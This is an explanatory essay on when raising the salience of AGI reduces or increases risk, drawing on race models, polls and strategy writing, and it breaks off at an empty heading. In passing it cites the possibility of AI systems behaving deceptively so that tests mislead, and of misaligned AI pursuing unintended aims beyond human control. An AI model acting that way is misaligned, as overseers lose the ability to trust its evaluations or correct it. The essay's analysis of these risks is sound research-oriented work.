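# When does raising the salience of AGI do good? How timelines and race intensity change the answer

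## What is AGI salience, and how can raising it help or harm?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. AGI salience is how much attention and importance people give to the prospect of AGI relative to other subjects. Campaigners who warn about the technology raise its salience, as do company executives who promise AGI to investors. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from doing large-scale harm, disagree about whether raising it further is wise. More attention can win votes and money for safety rules and help governments agree on limits, but it can also convince a company or a government that it is worth getting AGI before anyone else does.

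### The main terms

Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Researchers still disagree about how capable a system must be to count as AGI. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require the mental breadth and skill of a well-educated adult, but leave out physical abilities and specialised job knowledge. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions, partly because, it argues, human abilities are not very general. Burnell and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, propose comparing a system with a sample of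 adults on ten mental faculties. They treat beating the median adult on all ten as a much lower bar than reaching the 99th percentile on all ten.

Timelines, which are estimates of when AGI will arrive, depend on the threshold chosen for AGI. Two people who agree on everything a system can do can still place AGI years apart because they use different thresholds. Short timelines put AGI within about five years, and long ones put it more than ten years away.

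In an AI race, companies or states compete to reach AGI first, and each has a reason to be less careful to move faster. Race intensity is how much money, talent and political support the rivals already commit to winning, and how much risk they accept.

### Attention as a hazard

Drawing attention to an idea can add risk even when the idea is already public. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, called this an attention hazard. It is a type of information hazard, which is a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or helps someone to cause it. Bostrom explained that someone who wants to do damage has countless methods to choose from and must guess which would work best. If defenders talk mostly about viruses, that person can infer that viruses are more promising than explosives. The more accurately defenders focus the discussion on their worst weaknesses, the more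 an attacker learns from it.

The listener in Bostrom's example means harm, but drawing attention to AGI can be dangerous even when the listener doesn't, because it can lead to haste. A finance ministry or a technology company also has a long list of things it could fund, and a year of headlines can move AGI to the top without anyone leaking a secret. The definition also covers only true information, whereas a claim that AGI is three years away is a forecast, and a mistaken forecast can set off a spending race as easily as a correct one.

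Keeping quiet can also do harm. Bostrom noted that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because people infer that a guarded idea must be valuable. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Bostrom accepted that thinking about risks to humanity's survival might do more harm than good, but hoped the opposite was true. *Information Hazards* catalogues possible harms without weighing them against the benefits of information, so it shows that attention to AGI can do damage but not how much.

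### Two chains of effect

The disputed effects form two chains that begin at the same place.

| Step | Toward safety | Toward a race |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People notice that AGI may come and would matter | People notice that AGI may come and would matter |
| 2 | They conclude that haste could harm everyone | They conclude that whoever builds it first gains an advantage |
| 3 | They care enough to vote, lobby, donate or change jobs over it | They commit money, staff and political backing |
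| 4 | Governments pass rules, funders pay for safety research, or states negotiate a limit | New rivals enter, and existing ones spend more and test less |
| 5 | Developers have more time and better safeguards | Developers have less time and weaker safeguards |

The safety chain often stalls between the second step and the third. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said that AI is developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Such concern is different from salience. The political scientists Alex Kustov and James Dennison, writing for Good Authority (2024), stress that salience is relative because people have limited time and attention, so when they start to care more about one issue they may care less about another.

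The gap between believing AI is dangerous and ranking it as a top issue can be wide. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, while 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top-two issue.

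AP-NORC got a much higher figure in October. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 35% of adults counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, against 85% for the economy. Some of the gap between that 35% and Jain's 6% may be real growth over the summer, but much of it probably comes from the question. AP-NORC let people name as many issues as they liked, and Kustov and Dennison warn that people can then call everything important. Jain's question forced a choice, so 6% is the better guide to salience.

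The safety chain can still work when salience is low across the whole electorate. Kustov and Dennison describe "issue publics", small groups who care intensely about one subject, turn out for it, give money and press officials, and who often get their way against a larger but less interested majority. Campaigners also have public agreement to build on. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 86% of adults supported independent safety standards for AI even if the standards slowed development. With agreement that high, extra attention has more room to raise the issue's priority than to change people's opinion of it.

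Raising the salience of AGI can fuel a race by persuading far fewer people than it takes to pass a law or agree a treaty. A law needs a majority, and a treaty needs the consent of every state that could wreck it by staying out, but a single rich company or government can decide to join a race on its own. Some of the good effects also depend only on individual decisions. For example, an engineer who learns about the risks can move into safety research within a month, without any new law.

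### The friend who heard half the argument

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gave the best-known account of how a message meant for the first chain ends up in the second. In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (2023), Karnofsky imagines someone trying to make a friend care about AI risk. The speaker argues that AI could become enormously powerful within our lifetimes and that building it too quickly or carelessly could be dangerous. The speaker starts with AI's power, because the friend must believe in that before caring about the danger. The claim about power is also easier to grasp. The friend accepts it without fully taking in the danger, says that the people and countries they like must build powerful AI first, and sets out to help.

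In Karnofsky's terms, the friend has adopted the competition frame, in which the most important question is who builds powerful AI first. The speaker had hoped to pass on the caution frame, in which the main danger is that AI is built too fast and everyone loses.

Karnofsky's 2021 Cold Takes essay, *How to make the best of the most important century?*, describes the caution and competition frames. Someone who holds the caution frame wants more trust between the major powers, less investment in AI research, and standards that outsiders can monitor. Someone who holds the competition frame may instead want more AI investment in less authoritarian countries, faster progress at the laboratories with the wisest leaders, and often a harder line in foreign policy. Karnofsky admits that the split is not entirely clean, since a cautious person might want one country to hurry now to gain enough of a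 lead to slow down later.

Karnofsky takes both frames seriously but expects people to overrate competition. He argues that helping good people beat bad people is more stirring than avoiding an outcome that is bad for everybody, and that people are too sure which side is the good one. Speeding up a favoured company is also more lucrative and exciting than restraint. He worries most about national security officials, because he sees their culture as focused on staying ahead of other countries and thinks they have little interest in dangers that threaten all countries at once.

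The story has little evidence behind it. Karnofsky reports having seen something like it happen in several significant cases but declines to describe them, so nobody else can check how typical they were or whether the people involved would have joined the race anyway. The story is a convincing account of how the mistake could happen, but we can learn how often officials, investors or voters react as the friend did only from surveys, experiments and history.

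### Which messages are risky alone

Karnofsky advised people to avoid spreading two kinds of message on their own, rather than to keep silent. The first is that powerful AI is important or close, which invites the friend's response. The second is that AI is dangerous, without an explanation of how. This can feed the same ambition, because "dangerous" suggests "powerful". It also leaves people with a poor idea of the problem, so they may relax too early when developers fix the one fault they had heard about.

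The messages Karnofsky most wanted to spread give a would-be builder reasons to hesitate. The first is that all humans could end up in conflict with misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend. A person who believes that AI could harm whoever builds it has less reason to want to build it first. Another message is that AI systems might behave deceptively, so reassuring test results could be misleading. Karnofsky also wanted people to hear that developers should demonstrate safety before they deploy a powerful system, that alignment research (making AI pursue the intended aims) is admirable, that companies may need to act against ordinary commercial habit, and that the world is not ready.

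He preferred long conversations with people who already trust the speaker over posts that reach millions. His test was whether the listener could afterwards defend a reasonable position in a detailed discussion.

Readers disagreed with this in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where Karnofsky also posted the essay. One thought three short claims were enough: AI could be very powerful, building it too quickly could be dangerous, and society should therefore pay for a lot of safety research first. This reader argued that more detail would only slow the message down. Another worried that if a speaker explains one particular way AI could go wrong, listeners may think the whole problem is solved once someone rules that way out. Karnofsky agreed with the second reader.

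The first objection has more force than it seems to, because the three claims do include the danger and a remedy, and the friend never absorbed them. But a listener who already fears a rival may agree that the race as a whole is moving "too quickly" and still decide that the rival should be the one to slow down. The message about misaligned AI leaves less room for that response, since it applies to the listener's own project.

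### What counts as net good

People who worry about AGI usually count attention to it as doing net good if it makes catastrophe less likely than it would otherwise have been. They mostly discuss three kinds of catastrophe. People could lose control of AI systems that pursue their own aims, states could go to war over the technology or with it, or a small group could use AGI to seize power and keep it. The 2021 Cold Takes essay ranks misaligned AI as the worst outcome, followed by a world in which rival coalitions with extremely advanced technology try to outgrow or destroy one another, which might end in war or in permanent rule by one person.

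A slower path to AGI also delays any cures and wealth it would bring. This delay carries less weight on this measure because it is temporary, while the catastrophes in question may be permanent.

Someone who most wants one country to win will judge the same events differently. Suppose a briefing on AGI persuades a government to start a large national programme. By the measure above, this is probably a harm, since it adds a competitor and leaves everyone less time for safety work. Someone who thinks this government would use AGI better than its rivals may see the programme as the briefing's main benefit. Bostrom made the general point with the example of a criminal in hiding, for whom news of his whereabouts is a hazard even though it is good for the police.

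The two sides share an interest in keeping AI under control, because a country that wins the race and then loses control of its AI doesn't benefit from winning. How much they differ therefore depends largely on how hard alignment is, which specialists disagree about. Karnofsky cites an informal survey, sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, in which some respondents put the chance that alignment failures would drastically damage the future below 5% and others put it above 95%. People who think the risk is near the low end have good reason to care mostly about who wins, but the winner hardly matters if the risk is near the high end.

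### Attention that would have come anyway

Whether another warning about AI would do good is a different question from whether all the warnings so far have done good. Some people argue that the past warnings did more harm than good by drawing investment into AI. Karnofsky disagrees. He thinks that without any effort to raise awareness, there would perhaps be more time before dangerous AI arrives, but almost nobody would understand the risks, and he judges that world worse. Knowing whether he is right would not help a campaigner much in deciding what to do next week. That decision depends on the marginal effect, which is what one more speech, article or briefing changes given everything people have already heard.

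For that purpose, attention that would have come anyway doesn't count. Kustov and Dennison's review of the research on public opinion suggests that this could be most of the attention. Events and social trends often change salience more than deliberate messaging does, and politicians tend to make use of attention that already exists. Covid-19, for example, became the top concern of voters around the world whatever their leaders chose to talk about. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was a similar event for AI.

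Peter Slattery, a reader of Karnofsky's essay, drew the practical conclusion in a January 2023 comment. Everyone on LinkedIn was already seeing posts about ChatGPT, so Slattery thought it unlikely that a post about safety would be what alerted a reader to AI's potential and led them to speed it up. But Slattery had never seen a post there explaining the more serious risks. A post about safety would therefore add a good deal to readers' awareness of AI's dangers and almost nothing to their awareness of its power.

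Suppose an adviser briefs ten ministers on AGI, and nine of them would have read about it within the month anyway. Because of the briefing, one minister learns that AGI might be powerful, and the other nine learn it a few weeks early. If the briefing also explained how developers could lose control of such a system, and no newspaper was going to explain that, then the adviser is responsible for all ten ministers knowing it. So as AGI becomes common knowledge, a speaker's effect depends less on how much attention they add and more on what they say.

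A message can still reach someone the news missed, or give an idea authority that the headlines didn't. Arriving a few weeks early can also matter if a budget closes in the meantime.

### The four conditions

How the two chains compare for the next piece of attention depends on four conditions.

- **Timelines:** a company or state that starts racing now may come too late to matter if AGI is near, but rules and safety research then have less time to work as well.
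- **Race intensity:** where rivals already move about as fast as they can, a state of affairs known as saturation, more attention adds little speed.
- **Tractability of an agreement:** public concern does far more good when extra effort has a fair chance of producing a common rule, a limit on AI development that binds every leading developer at once.
- **Audience:** the same warning can make one listener cautious and send another, like Karnofsky's friend, off to compete.

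## How does attention change behaviour inside a technology race?

A headline or a warning may push a team racing for AGI to take less care, depending on what the team thinks it would lose by coming second, how bad it thinks a disaster would be, and how close it thinks its rivals are. Game theorists have modelled such races by assuming that each team makes its best choice given what it expects the others to do.

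### A race in which care costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the model that several later papers extend. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number representing its talent, money and other resources, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

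The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.75 has a 75% chance of building a working AI and a 25% chance of causing a disaster that hits every team. The winner gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster.

A team that loses to a successful rival gets a payoff of 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. At e = 0.4 a team regards a rival's win as 40% as bad as a disaster (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*).

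Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by some amount, which we can call the lead, and chooses a safety level s. To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − lead. It therefore compares two payoffs:

- If it overtakes, it wins with a safety level of about s − lead, so it expects s − lead.
- If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, so it expects (1 − e) × s.

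Staying behind is at least as good when (1 − e) × s ≥ s − lead, which simplifies to s ≤ lead/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without giving the follower a reason to overtake, so it chooses lead/e, or 1 if lead/e is greater than 1:

leader's safety = min(1, lead/e)

Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result, as do Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, where it is a special case of a more general model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also find that the follower's safety is (1 − e) times the leader's. When the lead is smaller than e, this equals the leader's safety minus the lead, so the follower is exactly level with the leader and could win by cutting its safety slightly. That threat keeps the leader's precautions down.

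### How much enmity matters

With a lead of 0.3, the follower would have to give up 30 percentage points more safety than the leader to catch up, because the model measures capability and safety in the same units.

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.333 | 66.7% |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 70% |

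If a wave of publicity about AGI convinces both teams that losing would be twice as bad as they had thought, e rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and the risk of disaster rises from 25% to 62.5%. A warning that makes them less afraid of losing, relative to disaster, lowers the risk. If e falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the risk falls from 62.5% to 40%, and if e falls from 0.4 to 0.3, it falls from 25% to zero.

If e is already 1, the risk is 70% and more alarm about losing can't raise it, because the follower has already given up all its precautions. Armstrong and colleagues don't analyse enmity above 1, where a team would rather see a disaster than see a rival win, but the same logic applies. The follower has no safety left to trade for speed, so a leader who is ahead by 0.3 can keep a safety level of 0.3 however high enmity rises.

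The first increases in enmity (e) add the most risk. Raising e from 0.4 to 0.5 adds 15 percentage points of risk, while raising it from 0.9 to 1.0 adds about 3. Emery-Xu and colleagues find a similar pattern in their simulations: when a small advantage nearly guarantees victory, a race can come close to its maximum danger while enmity is still low. A mild warning therefore does little in a race where e = 1, because lowering e to 0.9 reduces risk by only about 3 points. To make a large difference, a campaigner would have to drastically change how the rivals view losing.

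The 70% ceiling holds only for a lead of 0.3. If attention brings the follower enough new money to shrink the lead to 0.1, the ceiling rises to 90%. So even when fear of losing is already at its maximum, attention can still make the race worse by narrowing the lead.

### The prize and the danger in one number

Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity in a race can come from the competitors' relationship or from the technology itself. States may already be rivals. They presume, for example, that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain rather than Germany. Or the technology may give the winner such an advantage that coming second is dangerous in itself. Even bitter enemies have little reason to cut corners when developing a new fighter jet, because having a slightly worse jet does the loser little harm.

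A message about AGI can change both the advantage people expect and the disaster they fear, and e combines the two. Let W be the value a team puts on winning, L the value of losing to a successful rival, and D the value of a disaster. Rescaling these so that winning counts as 1 and disaster as 0, as the model does, gives

e = (W − L) / (W − D)

Suppose W = 10, L = 6 and D = 0, so that e = 0.4 and, with a lead of 0.3, the risk of disaster is 25%. Then a briefing convinces both teams that AGI would be far more valuable to whoever gets it, and W rises to 30. This raises e to 24/30 = 0.8 and the risk to 62.5%. If the briefing also convinces them that a disaster would be much worse than they had assumed, and D falls to −30, then e = 24/60 = 0.4 and the risk is 25% again.

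Karnofsky's friend noticed the rise in W but not the fall in D. But even a speaker who conveys both may only cancel out the harm. To make the race safer, the message has to increase people's sense of the danger proportionally more than their sense of what they would gain by winning.

The message also has to reach both teams. The model gives every team the same e, but Emery-Xu and colleagues consider states that differ in how much they mind a disaster. They find that the race becomes safer, or at least no more dangerous, when states mind a disaster more on average. They suggest that democracies may mind disasters more than autocracies do, and find that a democracy takes fewer precautions against an autocratic rival than against another democracy, because it responds to the rival's corner-cutting. By the same reasoning, a country that grows more cautious while its rival doesn't will give up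 some of its new caution to keep up.

### New entrants

Publicity can also bring in new competitors. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team's capability is drawn at random from the same range, so the top two teams are likely to be closer when there are more teams. Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and consider a rival's win as bad as a disaster (e = 1). If full precautions would set a team back by the whole gap between the strongest and weakest possible teams, the average risk of disaster is 67% with two teams, 75% with three and 83% with five.

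Some entrants raise the risk far more than these averages suggest, and others don't raise it at all. Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.9, its nearest rival has 0.6, and e is 0.4, so that the risk is 25%. If a headline persuades a third team with a capability of 0.5 to join, the risk stays the same, because only the gap between the top two matters. If the newcomer's capability is 0.8, the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.25, and the risk rises to 75%. Attention is therefore much more dangerous when it draws in a rich company with good engineers than when it draws in fifty small start-ups.

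Adding teams can make a technology race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks. If capability also matters much more for winning than cutting corners does, adding teams makes it less likely that a weak team wins.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more companies moves resources toward speed and raises the risk of doom once AGI arrives. Giving each company more money always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers that risk when the number of companies is below a threshold and raises it above the threshold. With few rivals, the extra money can pay for more safety as well as more speed. So investment that follows a surge of attention does more harm in a crowded industry than in one with two or three companies.

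### What rivals know about each other

Attention also spreads information about who is ahead. A government that had barely thought about AGI may start to collect intelligence on foreign laboratories, and newspapers may start to rank them. Armstrong and colleagues compared situations in which teams know everyone's capability, only their own, or nobody's, not even their own.

Knowing nothing about your own ability sounds odd, but Armstrong and colleagues thought it close to the state of AI research when they wrote. People knew what resources they had, without knowing how hard AI would be or which route would get there. Their formulas give these risks for two teams:

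| What teams know | Capability matters a lot, e = 1 | Cutting corners matters a lot, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

(In the middle column the range of possible capabilities is 2, twice the full cost of precautions. In the right-hand column it is 0.5, half that cost.)

Ignorance is safest in both columns, which led Armstrong and colleagues to describe knowledge of capabilities as an information hazard. The order of the other two rows differs between the columns. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close contests, because a leader with a rival just behind it has to cut its precautions. When capabilities are private, the danger comes from weak winners, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. Among bitter rivals in a field where capability matters a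 lot, close contests are more common than weak winners, so public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge.

This result rests on an assumption that Emery-Xu and colleagues drop. In the original model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its advantage. Real research involves luck, so they give the better-placed state only a better chance. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, state 1 wins with probability

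exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

The number m is the race's decisiveness. With an advantage of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time when m = 1, 73% when m = 10, and 99% when m = 50. As m grows without limit, the race becomes the one Armstrong and colleagues studied.

Information about each other's capabilities can calm a race or make it more dangerous. If states learn that they are far apart, they race less hard, since the follower has little hope of catching up and the leader has little need to hurry. If they learn that they are close, both cut their precautions sharply to get ahead. This second effect is larger in a decisive race, because a tiny gain in speed can settle the outcome. When luck plays a bigger part, the calming effect is larger, because cutting corners gains a state little even in a close contest. For the values that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge becomes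 more dangerous than private knowledge once m, the decisiveness of the race, passes about 6.

So the earlier finding that public information is more dangerous than private information holds only when decisiveness is high, as Emery-Xu and colleagues say in an earlier version of their paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Another part of the original result still holds: states are never worse off when none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own.

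Historical cases illustrate the two effects. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in a close race with the United States, and everyone could see how far it had got. President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority for the American satellite programme, which was suffering delays. He now did, the race sped up sharply, and the first American satellite was in orbit by the end of January 1958.

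In the intercontinental missile race of the same years, Soviet leaders hid their weakness by boasting about missiles they didn't have, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly, and by 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles against the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information could have prevented a dangerous build-up. But by their own figures, the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, four years after it learned that it was ahead. A government that has already committed its factories and budgets may keep building even after it learns that its rival is far behind.

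The cases, which include South Africa's secret nuclear programme and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, were chosen to fit the four combinations of close or distant rivals and public or private knowledge. They show that the model's logic is plausible, but not how often it holds.

Attention can also change how decisive people believe the race to be. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states which expect rapid and certain progress probably see the race as highly decisive, and they warn that giving in to unfounded hype may add needless risk. Their example was the excitement over language models, which they contrasted with the views of experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. AI has since advanced fast enough to weaken the example, but the mechanism remains. Telling a government that AGI is near and that the route to it is clear also implies that each small step could decide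 the race. In their model, that belief raises the risk even if the prize, the danger and the number of rivals stay the same.

### Racing when everyone shares the danger

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026; first appeared December 2025) treats the race as a question of who deploys AGI first. Tan argues that the danger of a catastrophe, however large, won't stop the race if the catastrophe would hit everyone equally.

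Let V be the value of AGI, p the chance that it is safe when someone deploys it, D the cost of a disaster, and C the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

- deploy first: p × V − (1 − p) × D − C
- let the rival deploy first: −(1 − p) × D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Deploying first is better whenever p × V is greater than C, however large D is.

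Suppose V = 8, D = 10, C = 1 and p = 0.5. Deploying first is worth −2, and letting the rival do it is worth −5. Each player would prefer that nobody deployed, but both rush because −2 is better than −5. Without a rival, deployment would make sense only if V were above 12, but fear of the rival makes it attractive once V passes 2. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". If a warning convinces both players that the damage from a disaster, D, would be 100 rather than 10, the lower threshold stays at 2 and the upper one rises to 102, so the region widens and the race continues.

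Tan concludes that even a serious AI accident would do little to slow the race unless it led to new rules that changed the payoffs. As evidence, Tan notes that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning about extinction. Tan's model would explain this, but leaders may instead have doubted the warnings.

The result depends on what a player expects the rival to do. The second payoff assumes that the rival will deploy if the player waits. If the rival would wait as well, then nobody deploys, both get 0, and 0 is better than −2. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, works out when this matters. If one side pauses, the other does better to pause as well when the chance of disaster is above

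V / (V + D)

With V = 8 and D = 10, the threshold is 44%. It falls to 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the race has two stable outcomes, one where both sides build and one where both pause. A warning about the danger can therefore make a pause stable, but only if each side is confident that the other will keep to it.

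*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, reaches a similar conclusion. In its model of two countries, cooperation becomes more stable when they think the downsides of AGI outweigh the advantage of being first, although they may still race. Tan replies that the model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way each side assumes the other will keep accelerating. They therefore disagree mostly about whether a country that is already racing can come to believe that its rival would stop.

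Tan's result also needs the chance of disaster to be the same whoever deploys first. If a player thinks its own AI would be safer than the rival's, the danger no longer cancels out, and deploying first gains an extra value:

D × (own chance of a safe AI − rival's chance of a safe AI)

Tan calls this the saviour premium. If a laboratory believes it has a 50% chance of building a safe AI and its rival a 40% chance, the premium is 1 when D = 10 and 10 when D = 100. The more seriously the laboratory takes the danger, the harder it races. Tan believes this describes the reasoning of Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI, each of whom has defended building powerful AI partly by pointing to less careful or less trustworthy rivals.

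The premium also explains why warnings help in the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, where the disaster is just as widely shared. There, a follower can overtake the leader only by taking fewer precautions. Its AI would then be less safe than the leader's, so its premium is negative and becomes more negative as D grows. A warning therefore slows a team that knows it would have to cut corners to win, but speeds up a team that considers itself the responsible one. Few teams think of themselves as reckless, which favours the pessimistic reading that warnings speed up the race. Karnofsky's preferred message about misaligned AI counteracts this effect, because a team that doubts its own safeguards sees less difference between the chance of disaster if it wins and the chance if a rival does.

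Warnings can also help change the payoffs. Tan considers a penalty that falls only on whoever deploys an uncertified system, so it doesn't cancel out between rivals. In the example, a penalty of 10 would raise the threshold for rushing from V = 2 to V = 12. Closing the whole gap between private and social interest would take a penalty of twice D, and Tan accepts that nobody could post collateral on the scale of a global catastrophe. Another option is to share the prize. If the loser got 40% of it, the threshold would rise to 10, and the players would no longer rush for a prize of 8.

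Bova and colleagues find the same effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model when they add a "windfall clause", a promise by companies to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If companies promise half of those profits and value the causes that receive the money as highly as their own profits, enmity halves. In the earlier example, that lowers e from 0.8 back to 0.4 and the risk from 62.5% to 25%. Public pressure could support these reforms, so attention might lower the risk through them even where warnings alone don't.

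### What the models assume and leave out

Nobody has measured enmity, decisiveness or the rate at which safety trades off against speed for any real laboratory. The percentages above show the direction and size of changes under the stated assumptions and are not forecasts. Some precautions may also barely slow a laboratory down, or even speed it up, for instance when a more controllable system is also a more useful product. To that extent, the models overstate the pressure to skimp on safety.

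Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous when the loser's precautions matter too, because each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. If both states' precautions count equally and enmity is 0.9, states that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, choose only 55% of the safety they would otherwise choose. The assumption that the loser's precautions matter is closer to a world in which several companies release powerful systems within months of each other.

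Capability is fixed in both of these models. A team can trade safety for speed, but it can't raise more money, hire more researchers or decide that the race is too expensive to join. Abraham and colleagues criticise the model of Armstrong and colleagues for leaving out the motives behind investment, and Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their own model leaves out the decision to enter. These are serious omissions for studying attention, because raising money and drawing in new rivals are two of the main effects that publicity about AGI might have.

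Armstrong and colleagues' model also leaves out time. The teams choose once, and the risk is the same whether the race lasts two years or twenty. Newer models fill part of this gap. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) deals with how fast laboratories race, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can slow down or pause at any moment.

The models also assume that teams calculate correctly. People in laboratory games do behave broadly like the modelled teams, and in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), those who fell behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Companies and governments are also made up of people who disagree, so a warning that fails to persuade a chief executive may still persuade engineers or a minister.

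The basic race model leaves out voters, regulators and safety researchers outside the teams. Most of the good that attention might do would come from influencing these people, while much of the harm happens inside the race. A calculation that relies only on race models will therefore tend to make raising the salience of AGI look worse than it is.

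## Does attention do more good when AGI is near or when it is far off?

A warning about AGI takes time to lead to a law or create a new rival. A law depends on public opinion, a legislature and a regulator, while a rival has to secure a budget, hire staff and build data centres. If AGI arrives before one of these processes finishes, the warning never has that effect. People who worry about AI have drawn opposite conclusions from this. Some would keep quiet if they thought AGI was near, while others think raising the alarm is more dangerous when it is far off.

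### The case for keeping quiet when AGI is near

In *AGI Timelines in Governance* (2022), Siméon Campos and Amber Dawn Ace compare what would make sense if AGI came before 2030 with what would make sense if it came later. For the earlier case, they suggest not publicising AGI risk to the general public. Like Karnofsky, they think that warning about AI's dangers also advertises its power, so a public campaign might draw governments into the race sooner. They add that governments and defence establishments have a worrying record of disregarding the dangers of powerful technologies. If AGI comes later, governments will probably know about its power anyway, so a campaign would tell them little new about it and could focus on the risks.

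Campos and Ace expected publicity to achieve little before 2030, because advocates would first have to change public opinion, and politicians would act only once their voters cared. They saw a 70% chance that national policy would have no strong good effects if AGI came before 2030. By "strong" they meant something like forcing laboratories to cut their best models off from outside networks during training.

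Part of this reasoning also weakens the case for the advice. Campos and Ace thought that an organisation starting from scratch was unlikely to catch up within a couple of years, because the existing developers had built up so much expertise. By that logic, a government that became alarmed in 2023 and started its own programme would also struggle to build AGI by 2030, so its late entry would do limited harm. The advice makes more sense if governments instead fund the companies that already lead, because a large grant could speed those companies up within a year or two, while a new law might take much longer.

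Campos and Ace gave this advice a probability of 60%, the lowest for any strategy they recommended. That is the chance that avoiding publicity is more useful when AGI is near than when it is far, so someone could accept it and still think that publicity does good in both cases. Campos and Ace also made an exception where governments already discuss AGI, writing that talking about accidents is then probably a good strategy. The governments of the leading AI countries discuss AGI in late 2026, so the advice no longer covers them. It could still apply to a country whose leaders have barely thought about the subject.

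Campos and Ace instead wanted attention from a much smaller audience. They were 80% confident that outreach to senior researchers and highly motivated young people is a better bet if AGI is near. A researcher at a leading laboratory who starts to take the risk seriously may do more work on safety and less on making AI more capable, and may improve the odds that the laboratory's first AGI is aligned. They guessed that persuading a senior person would do at least ten times as much good over five years as persuading a junior one, though it would be much harder. This kind of attention can take effect in months because it doesn't require legislation.

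### How the 2022 forecasts have held up

The most important forecast for campaigners is that a shift in public opinion large enough to move the US government would probably take more than seven years. Four years after it was made, autumn polls show that most Americans think AI is developing too fast and support independent safety standards even if they slow development. The polls don't show how far opinion has moved, and people may approve of safety standards for almost any technology. Still, the public agreement that campaigners were expected to need seven years or more to win already exists.

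But Campos and Ace's argument depended on voters caring, because politicians notice what voters care about. Few voters in Jain's poll ranked AI among their top issues. So the forecast looks too pessimistic about what people believe, but it may still be right about how much they care.

Campos and Ace's forecast that AGI before 2030 would come from an organisation already working on it (85%) is still unresolved. They named OpenAI and DeepMind as the most likely winners and didn't mention Anthropic, which started in 2021 and is now one of the leaders. Their belief that newcomers can't catch up quickly now looks weaker, because Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 and its models were close to the best within about two years. They had noted that start-ups led by experienced researchers could do well but mostly lacked the money and computing power of OpenAI and DeepMind, both of which Musk could supply.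 How long a newcomer takes to catch up therefore depends on who is behind it, and publicity can produce a serious rival sooner if it reaches a billionaire than if it reaches a government ministry.

### The cost of a false alarm

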